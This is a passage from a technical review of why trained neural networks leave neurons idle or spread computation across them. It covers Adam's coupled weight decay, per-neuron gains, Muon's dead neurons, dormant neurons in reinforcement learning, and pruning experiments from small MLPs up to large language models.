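The entries are participation ratios. For ε, keeping the ratio fixed removed only about half of the effect, so something else must contribute there.

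### Earlier evidence on coupled decay

Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 hidden ReLU units on MNIST in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018). With Adam and coupled weight decay, the incoming weights of 70% of the units shrank to almost zero. No units shrank to zero with Adam without decay, or with SGD with momentum, which adds a running average of past gradients to each step. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 images, units at zero accounted for 53% of the parameters with Adam and none with AdamW.

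They attribute this to ReLU units that are inactive on most examples. Such a unit gets little gradient from the loss, so decay dominates its updates. They prove that with no gradient from the loss, Adam takes only about $\log\log(1/\delta)$ steps to shrink a weight to size $\delta$, compared with $\log(1/\delta)$ for SGD.

Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found the same pattern in a network with seven convolutional layers. Adam with coupled decay left about 70% of the filters inactive on CIFAR-10 and 47% on CIFAR-100. With decoupled decay the shares were 40% and 3%, so decoupling does not always keep filters in use. They point out that a filter which responds to few images rarely gets a gradient, but its weights decay at every step. Larger batches contain more images that activate such a filter, and on CIFAR-100 the inactive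 share fell from 57% with batches of 20 to 29% with batches of 160.

The task also affects how many filters are inactive. On ImageNet, the same kind of network had at most 0.2% inactive filters, presumably because a harder task leaves less spare capacity.

### Adam's ε and per-neuron gains

Adam divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients plus a tiny constant, ε, usually $10^{-8}$, which prevents division by zero. ε has almost no effect when gradients are much larger than it. In one of Sager and colleagues' networks, typical gradients fell to between $10^{-11}$ and $5 \times 10^{-11}$ late in training. With ε dominating the divisor, steps were hundreds of times smaller than usual, so weight decay could outweigh them even though it was decoupled. Sager and colleagues credit Dufort-Labbé and colleagues with the earlier finding that ε lets units with tiny gradients die.

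This network was a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 4,096 units in the layer they measured. Weight decay also applied to the parameters of the normalisation layers. When they limited decay to the weight matrices, as most current training code does, ε no longer dominated and the participation ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.82.

A gain is a trainable number that multiplies a neuron's input or output. Layer normalisation rescales the activities of a whole layer to a standard mean and spread, and usually gives each neuron a gain. Adding layer normalisation to the first hidden layer of the modular addition network lowered the participation ratio to 0.094. A trainable gain and bias without normalisation lowered it to 0.099, while layer normalisation without a gain left it between 0.53 and 0.58, so the gain causes the concentration.

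A short calculation suggests why. A neuron with a gain multiplies three decaying quantities, its incoming weights $u$, gain $\gamma$ and outgoing weights $v$. To produce a contribution $c$, it needs a sum of squares of at least

$$u^2 + \gamma^2 + v^2 \ge 3\,c^{2/3}$$

Splitting the contribution equally between two neurons raises this minimum by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or about 26%. Without gains, splitting a neuron leaves the minimum unchanged, so the bias toward fewer neurons comes from adding decayed gains.

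Mehta and colleagues' networks also had gains, in their batch normalisation layers. On CIFAR-100, training the gains ten times more slowly reduced the share of inactive filters from 47% to 33%. Replacing ReLU with leaky ReLU, which many engineers use to prevent dead units, reduced it only to 41%.

### Comparing optimisers

Sager and colleagues replaced Adam with eight other optimisers. Seven, including RMSProp and Muon, used coupled decay and gave participation ratios between 0.470 and 0.613. Only Nero, which rescales each neuron's gradient separately, spread the computation, with a ratio of 0.986.

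Nero also ran without weight decay, so the comparison does not show that rescaling each neuron separately is enough. Adam-mini is a better test. It uses one scaling factor per neuron but applies it to the gradient and coupled decay together, and its ratio was 0.586. Lion makes the updates of all neurons equally large and still gave a ratio of 0.535. Both results fit the idea that the balance between credit and decay matters, rather than the size of the update.

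Equal credit also has to apply to individual neurons. When Sager and colleagues equalised only the average credit of groups of eight or more neurons, the ratio stayed within about 0.02 of the standard network's. It rose to 0.70 for groups of four and 0.75 for pairs.

AdamW spread the computation across the neurons without any intervention. Its participation ratio on modular addition was 0.91, and equal credit raised it to 0.96. Sager and colleagues say their condition does not explain this difference. AdamW grokked within 20,000 epochs only at the strongest of the four weight decay settings they tried, so weak decay did not cause its high ratio.

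They also trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 393 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple stories. "Nearly unused" means the same here as before.

| Training | Nearly unused units | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, coupled decay | 24% | 1.378 |
| Adam, each unit's decay matched to its credit | 1.3% | 1.367 |
| Adam, equal credit with the ratio to decay unchanged | 31% | 1.388 |
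| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

With coupled decay, most of the nearly unused units were in the first two of the model's six blocks. The model is the only language model they tested, and it is tiny by current standards.

On some tasks the standard rule already used almost every unit, so equal credit had little to improve. A network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, had a participation ratio of 0.992 under the standard rule. Yaguchi and colleagues found 70% of units unused on MNIST, but their networks kept about 290 units whenever more were available, so a layer of 200 may need all its units. Concentration was strongest on sparse parity, where the label depends on three of 20 input digits. Equal credit raised the participation ratio there from 0.15 to 0.96.

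### Working neurons and width

Under the standard rule, wider layers use more neurons but a much smaller share of them. The effective count was 30 in a layer of 32, 154 in a layer of 256 and 332 in a layer of 2,048, so the share fell from 94% to 60% to 16%. With equal credit, the effective count in the widest layer was 2,046.

We can compare the studies by applying the growth exponent from the pruning experiments to units instead of weights. As before, an exponent of 1 means a constant share and 0 means a constant number. The exponents below, and the filter counts for Mehta and colleagues, are calculated from published figures.

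| Training and task | Measure | Units available | Units in use | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, coupled decay, modular addition | Effective count | 256 to 2,048 | 154 to 332 | 0.37 |
| Same | Left by magnitude pruning | 256 to 2,048 | 88 to 143 | 0.23 |
| Same, with equal credit | Left by magnitude pruning | 256 to 2,048 | 215 to 1,692 | 0.99 |
| Same, with layer normalisation | Neurons kept | 64 to 1,024 | about 26 at each width | 0 |
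| Adam, coupled decay, MNIST (Yaguchi and colleagues) | Units not at zero | 500 to 2,000 | 291 to 288 | 0 |
| Adam, coupled decay, CIFAR-10 (Mehta and colleagues) | Active filters | 480 to 1,856 | 370 to 557 | 0.30 |

Magnitude pruning here removes whole neurons, starting with those with the smallest outgoing norm, until test accuracy falls below 95%. Changing only how credit reaches the neurons raised the exponent from 0.23 to 0.99. Both networks had the same architecture and learned by gradient descent, so neither the architecture nor gradient descent can fully explain why the core grows.

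Schoots and colleagues found exponents between 0.82 and 1.00 for weights. They trained without weight decay and, as far as is known, without any other term that could outweigh a neuron's credit. Sager and colleagues' condition would therefore predict few idle neurons in the networks that Schoots's group trained. The group's MNIST results then differ from those of Yaguchi and colleagues as expected, although Yaguchi's group counted units at zero and Schoots's group pruned individual weights.

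Sager and colleagues also pruned greedily, removing at each step the neuron whose removal least harmed performance on the training pairs. This left 70 neurons of the standard network at width 256 and 73 at width 2,048. In the networks with equal credit, it left 155 and 171 neurons at those widths, and the 171 is about a tenth of what magnitude pruning left at width 2,048. A wide layer can therefore have nearly equal outgoing norms and still contain a small group of neurons that could do the task alone. Schoots and colleagues acknowledge that the same may be true of the large cores they found.

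### Robustness, compression and transfer

The spread network stays more accurate when neurons are deleted. When Sager and colleagues randomly deleted up to 80% of the first hidden layer's neurons, its test accuracy averaged 77%, against 67% for the concentrated network. When they deleted the neurons with the largest outgoing norms first, the averages were 58% and 33%. They got the same tolerance of random deletion by forcing the outgoing norms to be nearly equal without changing the gradients. This suggests that the tolerance depends on how the work is distributed across neurons, not on how training produced that distribution.

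The concentrated network is easier to compress. When neurons with the smallest outgoing norms were pruned first, 62% of its neurons could be removed before test accuracy fell below 90%, compared with only 20% of the neurons in the spread network.

Concentrated networks also learned subtraction faster after addition. They needed 640 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy, compared with 1,540 for spread networks and 1,410 for new ones. To find out why, Sager and colleagues removed the nearly unused neurons from concentrated networks, which left accuracy on addition unchanged. Learning subtraction then took 1,204 epochs instead of 652, so these neurons account for about two thirds of the advantage over spread networks.

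The advantage appears only on tasks that recombine the same frequencies. Multiplication uses different frequencies, and both kinds of pretrained network learned it more slowly than a new network. On tasks such as $(a + b + 7)$ modulo 31, where only the final layer has to change, both pretrained networks learned much faster than a new network, and the concentrated network had no consistent advantage over the other.

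### Neurons lost under Muon

Muon, an optimiser some developers now use to train large language models, can lose neurons in a different way. *NorMuon* (2025) describes how Muon combines recent gradients into one matrix and orthogonalises that matrix before updating the weights. Orthogonalising makes the update equally strong in every direction it acts on, but some neurons still get stronger updates than others.

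A layer with two inputs and three neurons might have combined gradients of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01). If these are the rows of a matrix, its two columns are already almost at right angles and of length 1, so Muon's orthogonalising hardly changes it. The third neuron's update stays about 70 times smaller than the others'. If the layer had only two neurons, orthogonalising would give both updates a length of 1. The problem therefore affects layers with more neurons than inputs, which are standard in transformers.

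Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, argue that a neuron with small updates contributes little and so continues to get small gradients. They found many dead neurons in language models they had trained with Muon. Rescaling each neuron's update to the same size after orthogonalising prevented this.

They then looked for dead neurons in two published models trained with Muon. They counted a neuron as dead if its share of the update was less than 1% of the average and its activity was less than 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, which has 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons were dead, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2 they examined the first layer, where about 2,340 of 8,192 neurons, or 28.6%, were dead. Almost all of these neurons were dead on web text, mathematics and code, so they are unlikely to be specialists for one type of text.

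Dewulf and colleagues call these checks preliminary because they had only the finished models and no record of their training. They also propose a competing optimiser, Aurora, so they have an interest in finding fault with Muon. Their results leave it unclear how much the dead neurons hurt performance. At 1.1 billion parameters, Aurora had a higher average benchmark score than Muon, 57.2 against 56.0, but the simpler method of rescaling each neuron's update scored 55.5.

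### Neurons lost when the data keep changing

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its own actions, so its training data change as its behaviour does. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the number of neurons with little or no activity grows during this training, across several algorithms and environments. Periodically resetting these neurons kept more of the network in use.

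In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the share of dormant neurons rose with the size of densely connected networks, and these networks' gradients collapsed late in training. Large networks with sparse connections largely avoided both problems.

Dormant neurons often accompany a loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data. Researchers have also reported this association in continual learning, where a network learns a sequence of tasks. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says it is unclear whether dormant neurons cause the loss or are only a symptom of it. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a newer method that chooses which neurons to reset by the size of their gradients, which is close to measuring credit, instead of by their activity.

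These findings seem to conflict with the transfer experiments, in which unused neurons made learning faster. Which weights have shrunk may explain the difference. In Sager and colleagues' networks, a neuron's outgoing weights shrink first, so it can still respond to its inputs, and training on a new task can bring it back into use. By contrast, a ReLU neuron that is inactive on every input gets no gradient from the loss, so gradient descent cannot revive it unless its inputs change.

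## Whether gradient training is the cause

Sager and colleagues changed the number of working neurons by changing how gradients reached them, so the learning rule can affect how much of a network is in use. It does not follow that gradient training caused the large cores in the pruning experiment. The argument that it did has four steps:

1. A wide network can implement the solution of a narrow one.
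2. After training, the wide network needs more weights than the narrow solution has.
3. Something therefore selects against the narrow solution.
4. That something is gradient training.

### Is there anything to explain?

Any wider network can implement the narrow solution with padding. Training can also find very small solutions in practice. In *Beyond Backpropagation*, Zhao (2026) trained a network of 334,336 weights on MNIST by changing or deleting randomly chosen weights. The final network had about 1,097 weights and was still more than 95.5% accurate.

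Whether a trained wide network appears to need more weights depends on how we choose which ones to remove. Magnitude pruning only gives an upper limit on the number needed. In Sager and colleagues' networks with equal credit, it gave a growth exponent of 0.99, but greedy pruning of the same networks gave only about 0.05. The low exponent makes "needs more weights" a weaker claim than it sounds, but it does not mean the removed neurons were idle, since they may still have contributed to the output. Schoots and colleagues did not try greedy pruning on their networks.

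The third step assumes that the narrow solution would be a likely outcome if nothing favoured the alternatives. We can check this for the 5x MLP, which has hidden layers of 1,500 and 500 units. To work like a 0.1x network, it has to use only 30 and 10 of those units and cut off the rest. This requires 14,700 near-zero weights between the idle units of the first layer and the ten working units of the second, and another 4,900 between the idle units of the second layer and the ten outputs. If we draw weights uniformly and count those within 1% of the maximum size as near zero, the probability that all 19,600 are near zero is $0.01^{19{,}600}$, or $10^{-39{,}200}$. A training method could therefore miss this arrangement without being biased against it. To reach it, the method would have to push those weights towards zero, and the pruning experiment used no weight decay that could do so.

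The large cores might therefore need no special cause, or might have one that has nothing to do with gradients.

### Noise left over from the starting weights

The simplest rival explanation is that magnitude pruning mostly measured the random starting weights. Both starting schemes in the pruning experiment draw weights uniformly between $-b$ and $b$, for some $b$ that depends on the layer. The smallest fraction $p$ of these weights are those with $|w| < pb$, and their share of the variance is

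$$\frac{\int_0^{pb} w^2\,dw}{\int_0^{b} w^2\,dw} = \frac{(pb)^3}{b^3} = p^3$$

Removing the smaller half of the weights therefore removes only 12.5% of the variance. If a unit has many inputs of similar size, the variance of its sum also falls by 12.5%. The correlation between its sums before and after pruning is then $\sqrt{1-p^3}$, or about 0.94. Neither $b$ nor the width appears in these results.

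In a lazy network, weights barely move during training, so pruning removes the ones that started smallest and does about the same damage at any width. Constant density across widths would then reflect the distribution of the starting weights, and would not show whether training tends to use more of them.

On this account, if the weights still had their starting distribution, each kind of network should fail after losing the same share of the variance at every width. We can check this against the densities that Schoots and colleagues measured, which the table converts into that share.

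| Networks | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 2x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, SGD | 2.5% | 12% | 18% | 23% | 31% |
| Conv-2, Adam | 1.1% | 10% | 19% | 26% | – |
| Conv-2, Adagrad | 9% | 31% | 35% | 35% | – |
| ResNet, SGD | 9% | 10% | 10% | 9% | – |

The ResNets and the three wider Conv-2 networks trained with Adagrad fit the prediction. The MLPs do not, because the widest lost twelve times as large a share of the variance before failing as the narrowest did. The calculation should fit narrow networks less well, since they usually move further from their starting weights, but the share lost is still rising between 2x and 5x. Leftover noise could explain much of the MLPs' density, though probably not how that density changes with width.

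Constant density does not show whether gradient training is the cause, because the mean-field limit also predicts constant density for networks whose units have changed a great deal. The overlap between the weights that were small before training and those that were small after it was meant to answer the question, but the published values are too unclear to use.

A better control would prune the learned changes. We would rank the weights by how far they moved during training, return the ones that moved least to their starting values, and see how many changes the network needs to keep its accuracy. If one weight went from 0.0500 to 0.0501 and another from 0.001 to 0.010, magnitude pruning would keep the first, which training hardly changed, and delete the second. Pruning the changes would do the opposite. If the number of necessary changes grew with width as fast as the measured core does,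 leftover noise would not be the explanation. The result would still not be a small network that works on its own, because the changes depend on the starting weights around them.

Training with weight decay can also remove the noise, since decay shrinks every weight that the loss gradient doesn't maintain, but it is slow. With the MLPs' step size of 0.001 and a typical decay strength of 0.0005, an otherwise unused weight takes about 1.4 million steps to halve. Decay can also change which solution training reaches, as when it empties units under Adam. A smaller core after decay would therefore be hard to interpret, so pruning the change is the cleaner test.

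An untrained baseline would take almost no compute. We could prune networks with random weights at each width and record the density at which they stop reproducing the labels they gave before pruning. Casper and colleagues used untrained networks this way when they deleted units, and the same comparison would show how much of the density in the pruning experiment was there before training.

Noise left over from the starting weights cannot fully explain the spread of computation in every case. When Sager and colleagues took a network whose computation was concentrated and switched it to equal credit, training spread the computation out again, long after the starting weights had stopped mattering.

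### Half-sized subnetworks outnumber small ones

Another explanation that doesn't involve gradients is that there are far more possible subnetworks of some sizes than of others. There are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 50 weights out of 100 and only about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ ways to choose 10. If a subnetwork's chance of working did not depend on its size, about 96% of the working subnetworks would keep between 40 and 60 of the 100 weights. In a network with a million weights, about 95% of them would be within 1,000 weights of half. Picking a working subnetwork at random would then give a density close to 50% at any width.

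Schoots and colleagues connect this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that performs well without training. Other researchers have proved versions of it under certain assumptions. To see why it is plausible, suppose we need a connection of a particular strength and can add up any selection of ten random weights. There are 1,024 possible sums, so one of them is probably close to the target. Of these, 672 use four, five or six weights, and only ten use a single weight, so a good match is much more likely to use about half of the weights than to use one.

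Ramanujan and colleagues found such subnetworks in Conv-2 networks with random weights. Schoots and colleagues report that the subnetworks solved CIFAR-10 with decent accuracy and that the best ones kept about 50% of the weights, though some that kept 30% to 70% also did well. Ramanujan and colleagues suggested that half-sized subnetworks did best because there are more subnetworks of that size.

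But these results are about existence and the argument needs abundance. If $N$ is the number of weights and $q_k$ is the share of subnetworks with $k$ weights that work, the number of working subnetworks of that size is

$$\binom{N}{k}\,q_k$$

Ramanujan and colleagues reported the best subnetwork they found at each size, which gives no estimate of $q_k$. Their search method, edge-popup, also learns which weights to keep, so the method itself may favour some sizes. In the example with 100 weights, subnetworks of 10 weights would have to work about $6 \times 10^{15}$ times as often as subnetworks of 50 for there to be equally many working ones of each size. Nobody can rule out a ratio that large without measuring it.

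It is also unclear how the number of possible subnetworks would affect the pruning experiment. At each size, magnitude pruning tests only the subnetwork with the largest weights, so the number of others makes no difference. The count could matter only by affecting which solution training reaches, and ordinary training doesn't switch weights on and off. The measured densities also don't cluster around 50%; they range from 29% to 78%, and average 32% in the widest MLPs. Counting is a good reason not to expect small cores by default, but it doesn't predict the results very well.

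### Does SGD choose functions much as random sampling would?

The mapping from parameters to functions could also be responsible. Even randomly drawn parameters produce some functions more often than others. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 if their weighted sum plus a constant is positive, and otherwise 0. If we draw both weights and the constant uniformly between −1 and 1, the unit outputs 1 for every input with probability 13/48, or 27%. It computes "and" with probability 1/48, or 2%, so the first function takes up thirteen times as much of the parameter space as the second before any training.

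Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, asked how far this kind of preference explains the functions that trained networks end up with. They compared two probabilities for each function $f$ that fits the training data $S$. The first, $P_{SGD}(f \mid S)$, is the probability that training from random starting weights ends at $f$. The second is the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes $f$, given that it fits the data:

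$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the probability that they fit the data. $P(S)$ does not involve a gradient.

In their main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They used 10,000 training images and identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions. To estimate $P_{SGD}$, they trained a million networks from different starting weights, stopped each one at the first epoch with no training errors, and counted how often each list of labels came up.

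They estimated $P_B$ using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that exactly describes random networks of infinite width. They could not estimate it by drawing weights, because practically no random network labels 10,000 images correctly. For squared error, they could condition the Gaussian process on the training data and sample from it directly. Cross-entropy loss required a further approximation.

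The two probabilities were close. The same few tens of functions, out of the $10^{30}$, accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. For most of these, the two estimates agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with Adam and three other optimisers, with convolutional networks on images of clothing, and with a recurrent network on film reviews. They conclude that the parameter mapping is the main source of the preference for functions that generalise, and that SGD's contribution is secondary. Chiang and colleagues similarly argue in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023) that networks can generalise without an implicit bias from gradient descent.

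Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) explain why random sampling would do so well in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They studied functions of seven yes-or-no inputs and measured each function's complexity $K$ by how far its list of 128 outputs could be compressed. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so a learner that favoured no function over another would almost always pick a complex one. In standard networks, however, the probability of each function under random weights falls roughly as $2^{-K}$. The two factors cancel, so each level of complexity has roughly the same total probability, and the training data can then determine whether the network learns a simple function or a complex one.

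To vary this preference, they used networks with tanh units, which squash each sum into the range from −1 to 1, and made the starting weights eight times larger. The simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more likely than average, but this no longer offset the much larger number of complex functions. After training, these networks generalised much worse on simple tasks. Multiplying the probabilities from random networks by a term for the fit to the data also predicted the complexity of SGD's solutions well.

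### Where the comparison breaks down

The match depends on how strongly the mapping favours a few functions. When the 2021 study replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones, the average test error was 13.4% for trained networks and 5.8% for random sampling. The functions found by both methods still made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling, but only 24.3% under training.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, adds the more important condition that, for the wide networks in the earlier study, the match holds only if the weights in all layers but the last stay close to their starting values. Under the same condition, magnitude pruning mostly measures starting weights. The sampling explanation is therefore most reliable for networks in which the measured density is least informative about training.

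Training and random sampling matched less closely for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They had similar overall accuracy but classified different images correctly. Trained networks misclassified two of the images only about 5% of the time, compared with about 75% for randomly sampled networks. Mingard takes this as a sign that the optimiser learned features the random network lacked.

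A difference in accuracy does not always mean that a network has learned features, though. In tanh networks with starting weights five times the usual size, trained networks had an average error of 9.8% on MNIST, compared with 41% for single random samples. But a majority vote over many random samples would have had an error of about 10%. Training seems to have produced something close to the average of the samples, which is much less noisy than any one of them.

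In their 2025 study of simplicity bias, Mingard and colleagues similarly concede that SGD may add useful biases of its own, probably by enabling feature learning. Their argument is about why over-parameterised networks generalise at all, not why some generalise better than others.

### Simple functions with large implementations

Even a perfect match between $P_B$ and $P_{SGD}$ would not settle the hypothesis, which is about how networks implement functions. The padded network and the doubled network compute the same function, so they count towards the same $P_B$ and the same $P_{SGD}$. SGD could therefore reach every function exactly as often as random sampling does and still implement it with a different number of weights.

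Mingard shows the difference in a simplified network whose settings correspond one to one to logical formulas made of "and" clauses joined by "or". The formulas "a" and "a or (a and b)" are true in the same cases, but the second is longer and so needs a larger network. Random sampling in this model strongly favours functions that can be written as a short formula. Adding weight decay made training more likely to find the short formula itself, which also improved generalisation.

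For ordinary networks, we can estimate what random sampling would do to the weights. Let $D_i$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between weight $i$'s distribution after conditioning on the data and its starting distribution. If the $N$ starting weights are independent, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\ln\frac{1}{P(S)}$$

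The data can change the weights only by a limited total amount, and a wide network shares that amount among more weights. The 2021 network had about 1.85 million weights. If random weights fit the 10,000 training labels no more often than coin flips would, then $P(S) = 2^{-10{,}000}$ and the average divergence per weight is at most 0.0037. This assumption is pessimistic because such networks are strongly biased towards simple functions. By a standard inequality, the expected share of weights below any given size, relative to their starting range, can then change by at most about 4 percentage points.

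Random sampling would therefore produce a wide network full of ordinary-sized weights without any gradient training. The bound applies to the average over all weights, so it barely constrains the 1,024 output weights. These are few enough for the data to change them completely, so some units could still end up idle, but nothing in the sampling favours idle units. If Schoots and colleagues had found large cores in networks sampled like this, they could not have attributed them to gradient descent.

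There is also evidence that gradient training makes smaller implementations possible. Mingard describes five-layer convolutional networks trained on MNIST with different numbers of units feeding the final layer. The network needed about 1,000 of these units to fit the training data when only the final layer was trained and the rest kept random weights, but 20 were enough when gradient descent trained all the layers. Learning the features reduced the number of units required in this case, although a network with 1,000 units may still spread its computation over them.

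### Evolved image networks

We can test whether gradients matter by comparing gradient training with methods that don't use them. Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, provides an unusual comparison. A small network produced each image by turning the coordinates of each pixel into a colour, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined these networks.

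*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the evolved networks as unusually sparse, with units that handle recognisable parts of the picture. It cites earlier work in which dense networks trained by SGD reproduced the same images closely, but with fragmented and overlapping internal features. When Do, Shah and colleagues kept an evolved network's wiring, randomised the weights on those connections and trained it with Adam, some of the organisation came back.

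They also took a dense trained network and repeatedly removed one of each pair of units with very similar activity, retraining after every round. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343. Three other pruning methods reached the same size, but did not produce comparably organised features. The dense solution therefore contained a lot of redundancy. However, because the network was retrained after each round, the 343 weights show how small it could become, not how many weights the dense network was using.

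The evolved networks differ from the trained ones in too many ways to single out gradients as the cause. NEAT's networks are small because it normally starts from a minimal network and adds units and connections over time. People also guided the evolutionary search by choosing images they found interesting, without a fixed target, whereas SGD trained networks to reproduce a finished picture. Gradient descent might produce equally sparse networks if training started with a few units and more were added only when needed.

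### Random changes in place of gradients

Zhao's experiments are more relevant here because they start from dense networks and use a standard task. The basic method picks a weight at random, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if the loss doesn't rise. A five-layer network with 256 units in each hidden layer, trained this way, reached 98.3% test accuracy on MNIST, about the same as one trained with Adam on the full dataset at every step.

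These networks were dense because their weights started nonzero and nothing removed them, which shows that density can arise without training favouring it. In a 21-layer network, Zhao counted an average of fewer than 0.5 successful changes per parameter over 500 epochs of 10,000 attempted changes each. More than half of the parameters must therefore have kept their starting values, yet the network classified about 97% of the test images correctly.

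In a second experiment, Zhao changed the networks only by setting one weight at a time to zero, keeping each deletion if the loss didn't rise. Networks of all three widths still reached 100% training accuracy. In the table below, the weight totals for the two wider networks are calculated from the architecture, and the last two columns from the totals and the published shares.

| Width | Weights at the start | Share left after 500 epochs | Weights left | Attempts per weight |
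|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 334,336 | about 1/3 | 111,000 | 15 |
| 512 | 930,816 | about 1/2 | 465,000 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 2,910,208 | about 2/3 | 1,940,000 | 1.7 |

At first glance, this search without gradients seems to tend even more strongly towards large cores than SGD does. The growth exponent is about 1.3, so the number of remaining weights grew faster than the network.

However, the wider networks may not have finished pruning. All three had the same 5 million attempts, which is 15 per weight in the narrowest network but fewer than two in the widest. If the method picks all weights equally often, it never tried about 18% of the weights in the widest network. Zhao does not say whether pruning had levelled off at each width. He does report that deletions become hard to find once the loss is low, so a wide network might instead reach a low loss after losing a smaller share of its weights,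 and then lose few more. Giving the widest network 15 attempts per weight, which would take about 4,350 epochs, would help to tell these explanations apart.

The network that ended with about 1,097 weights came from a third version, which mixed deletions with random changes, prioritised deletions and evaluated each change on half of the training images. The network also used layer normalisation, without which the same procedure left about 4% of the weights. These runs were all at width 256, so they don't show how the smallest reachable core grows with width.

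None of these experiments measured what Schoots and colleagues measured. A direct test would train two copies of each network, across several widths, from the same random weights, one by gradient descent and the other by Zhao's basic method, and stop both at the same loss. Magnitude pruning without retraining would then give a growth exponent for each method. If the two exponents were about equal, gradients would not be needed to explain the large cores. If only the networks trained by gradient descent had large cores, that would be the first direct support for the hypothesis. Pruning the learned changes in the same networks would show how much of either exponent came from weights that training had barely changed.

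## Large pretrained models

A language model learns to predict the next token, so every token in its training text is a training example. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens has a thousand examples for each parameter. It cannot fit all these examples exactly, so it is not over-parameterised in the usual sense.

The MNIST networks in the pruning experiment learned much the same task at every width, but a larger language model usually learns more than a smaller one, including rarer words and facts. If it also needs a larger core of weights, the extra weights may simply hold the extra knowledge.

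A training bias toward using most of the network could matter when the network has spare capacity. As a rough example, suppose each weight can store 2 usable bits and the training text contains 10 million bits of learnable patterns. A network of 50 million weights could store all of them in a tenth of its weights, so a bias could affect whether the rest stay idle. A network of one million weights has room for only 2 million bits, so if it learns as much as it can, it will be full with or without a bias.

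### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same text and compare them on something they all do equally well. Ideally, it would train every model to imitate the outputs of the smallest one, so that they all compute nearly the same function. It would then prune every model with the same rule and tolerance, leaving the remaining weights unchanged. Training every model on the same number of tokens is not enough, because a larger model then gets fewer tokens per parameter and may use less of its capacity.

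The nearest existing comparison is *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models from Pythia, a family of language models all trained on the same data in the same order. The models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". All six scored the right name above the wrong one at least 99% of the time, by similar margins.

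The researchers looked for the attention heads that retrieve the name. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information from one position in the text to another. They counted a head as a retrieval head if it attended to the relevant names often enough, using the same threshold for every model. The table also lists the total number of heads in each model, taken from Pythia's published architecture.

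| Model | Retrieval heads | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 98 | 384 | 26% |
| 1B | 27 | 128 | 21% |
| 1.4B | 105 | 384 | 27% |
| 2.8B | 283 | 1,024 | 28% |
| 6.9B | 266 | 1,024 | 26% |
| 12B | 389 | 1,440 | 27% |

The share of heads is nearly constant across model sizes, although the task is the same and the smallest model already solves it. The hypothesis would predict this for heads, with a growth exponent of about 1. But the count depends on where a head attends, and a head can attend to a name without affecting the answer. A few of the heads might also be enough to do the task.

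Gupta and colleagues then silenced the retrieval heads that contributed most to the answer. They measured the lost contribution in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. When silencing the heads removed 0.5 logits, the rest of the 410M model made up slightly more than the whole loss, but the 12B model's output was still missing about 0.38 logits.

Much of the repair came from heads that normally lower the answer's score but lowered it less when the retrieval signal weakened. These heads subtracted about 25% of the final margin in the 410M model but only 5% in the 12B model, so reducing their effect could restore less of the margin in the larger model. Other heads also compensated more fully in the small models.

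Deleting a working part can seem harmless because other parts compensate, and on this task that happens more often in small models. A deletion test could therefore underestimate how much of a small model is in use. However, when the researchers silenced a random half of the heads, the amount of compensation did not change steadily with model size.

### Pruning without changing the remaining weights

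The first studies of pruning and model size disagreed because they pruned in different ways. In *The Emergence of Essential Sparsity in Large Pre-trained Models*, Jaiswal, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed the smallest weights in one step from language models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, then fine-tuned the remaining weights on each test task. They could remove around 30% to 50% of the weights before performance fell by more than 1%.

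The limit depended more on the task than on model size. On one reasoning task it was about 60% for BERT-base, an early language model, and 40% for OPT-1.3B, which has about ten times as many parameters. Taken alone, these results suggest a roughly constant density. But the fine-tuning may have repaired some of the damage, so the results do not show how many weights the original models used.

Frantar and Alistarh (2023), in *SparseGPT*, pruned the whole OPT family, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, without fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. The table gives some of their results with half the weights removed. The last column is calculated from the perplexities.

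| OPT model | Unpruned | Magnitude pruning | SparseGPT | Rise in loss with SparseGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 27.66 | 193 | 36.85 | 0.29 |
| 1.3B | 14.62 | 17,000 | 17.46 | 0.18 |
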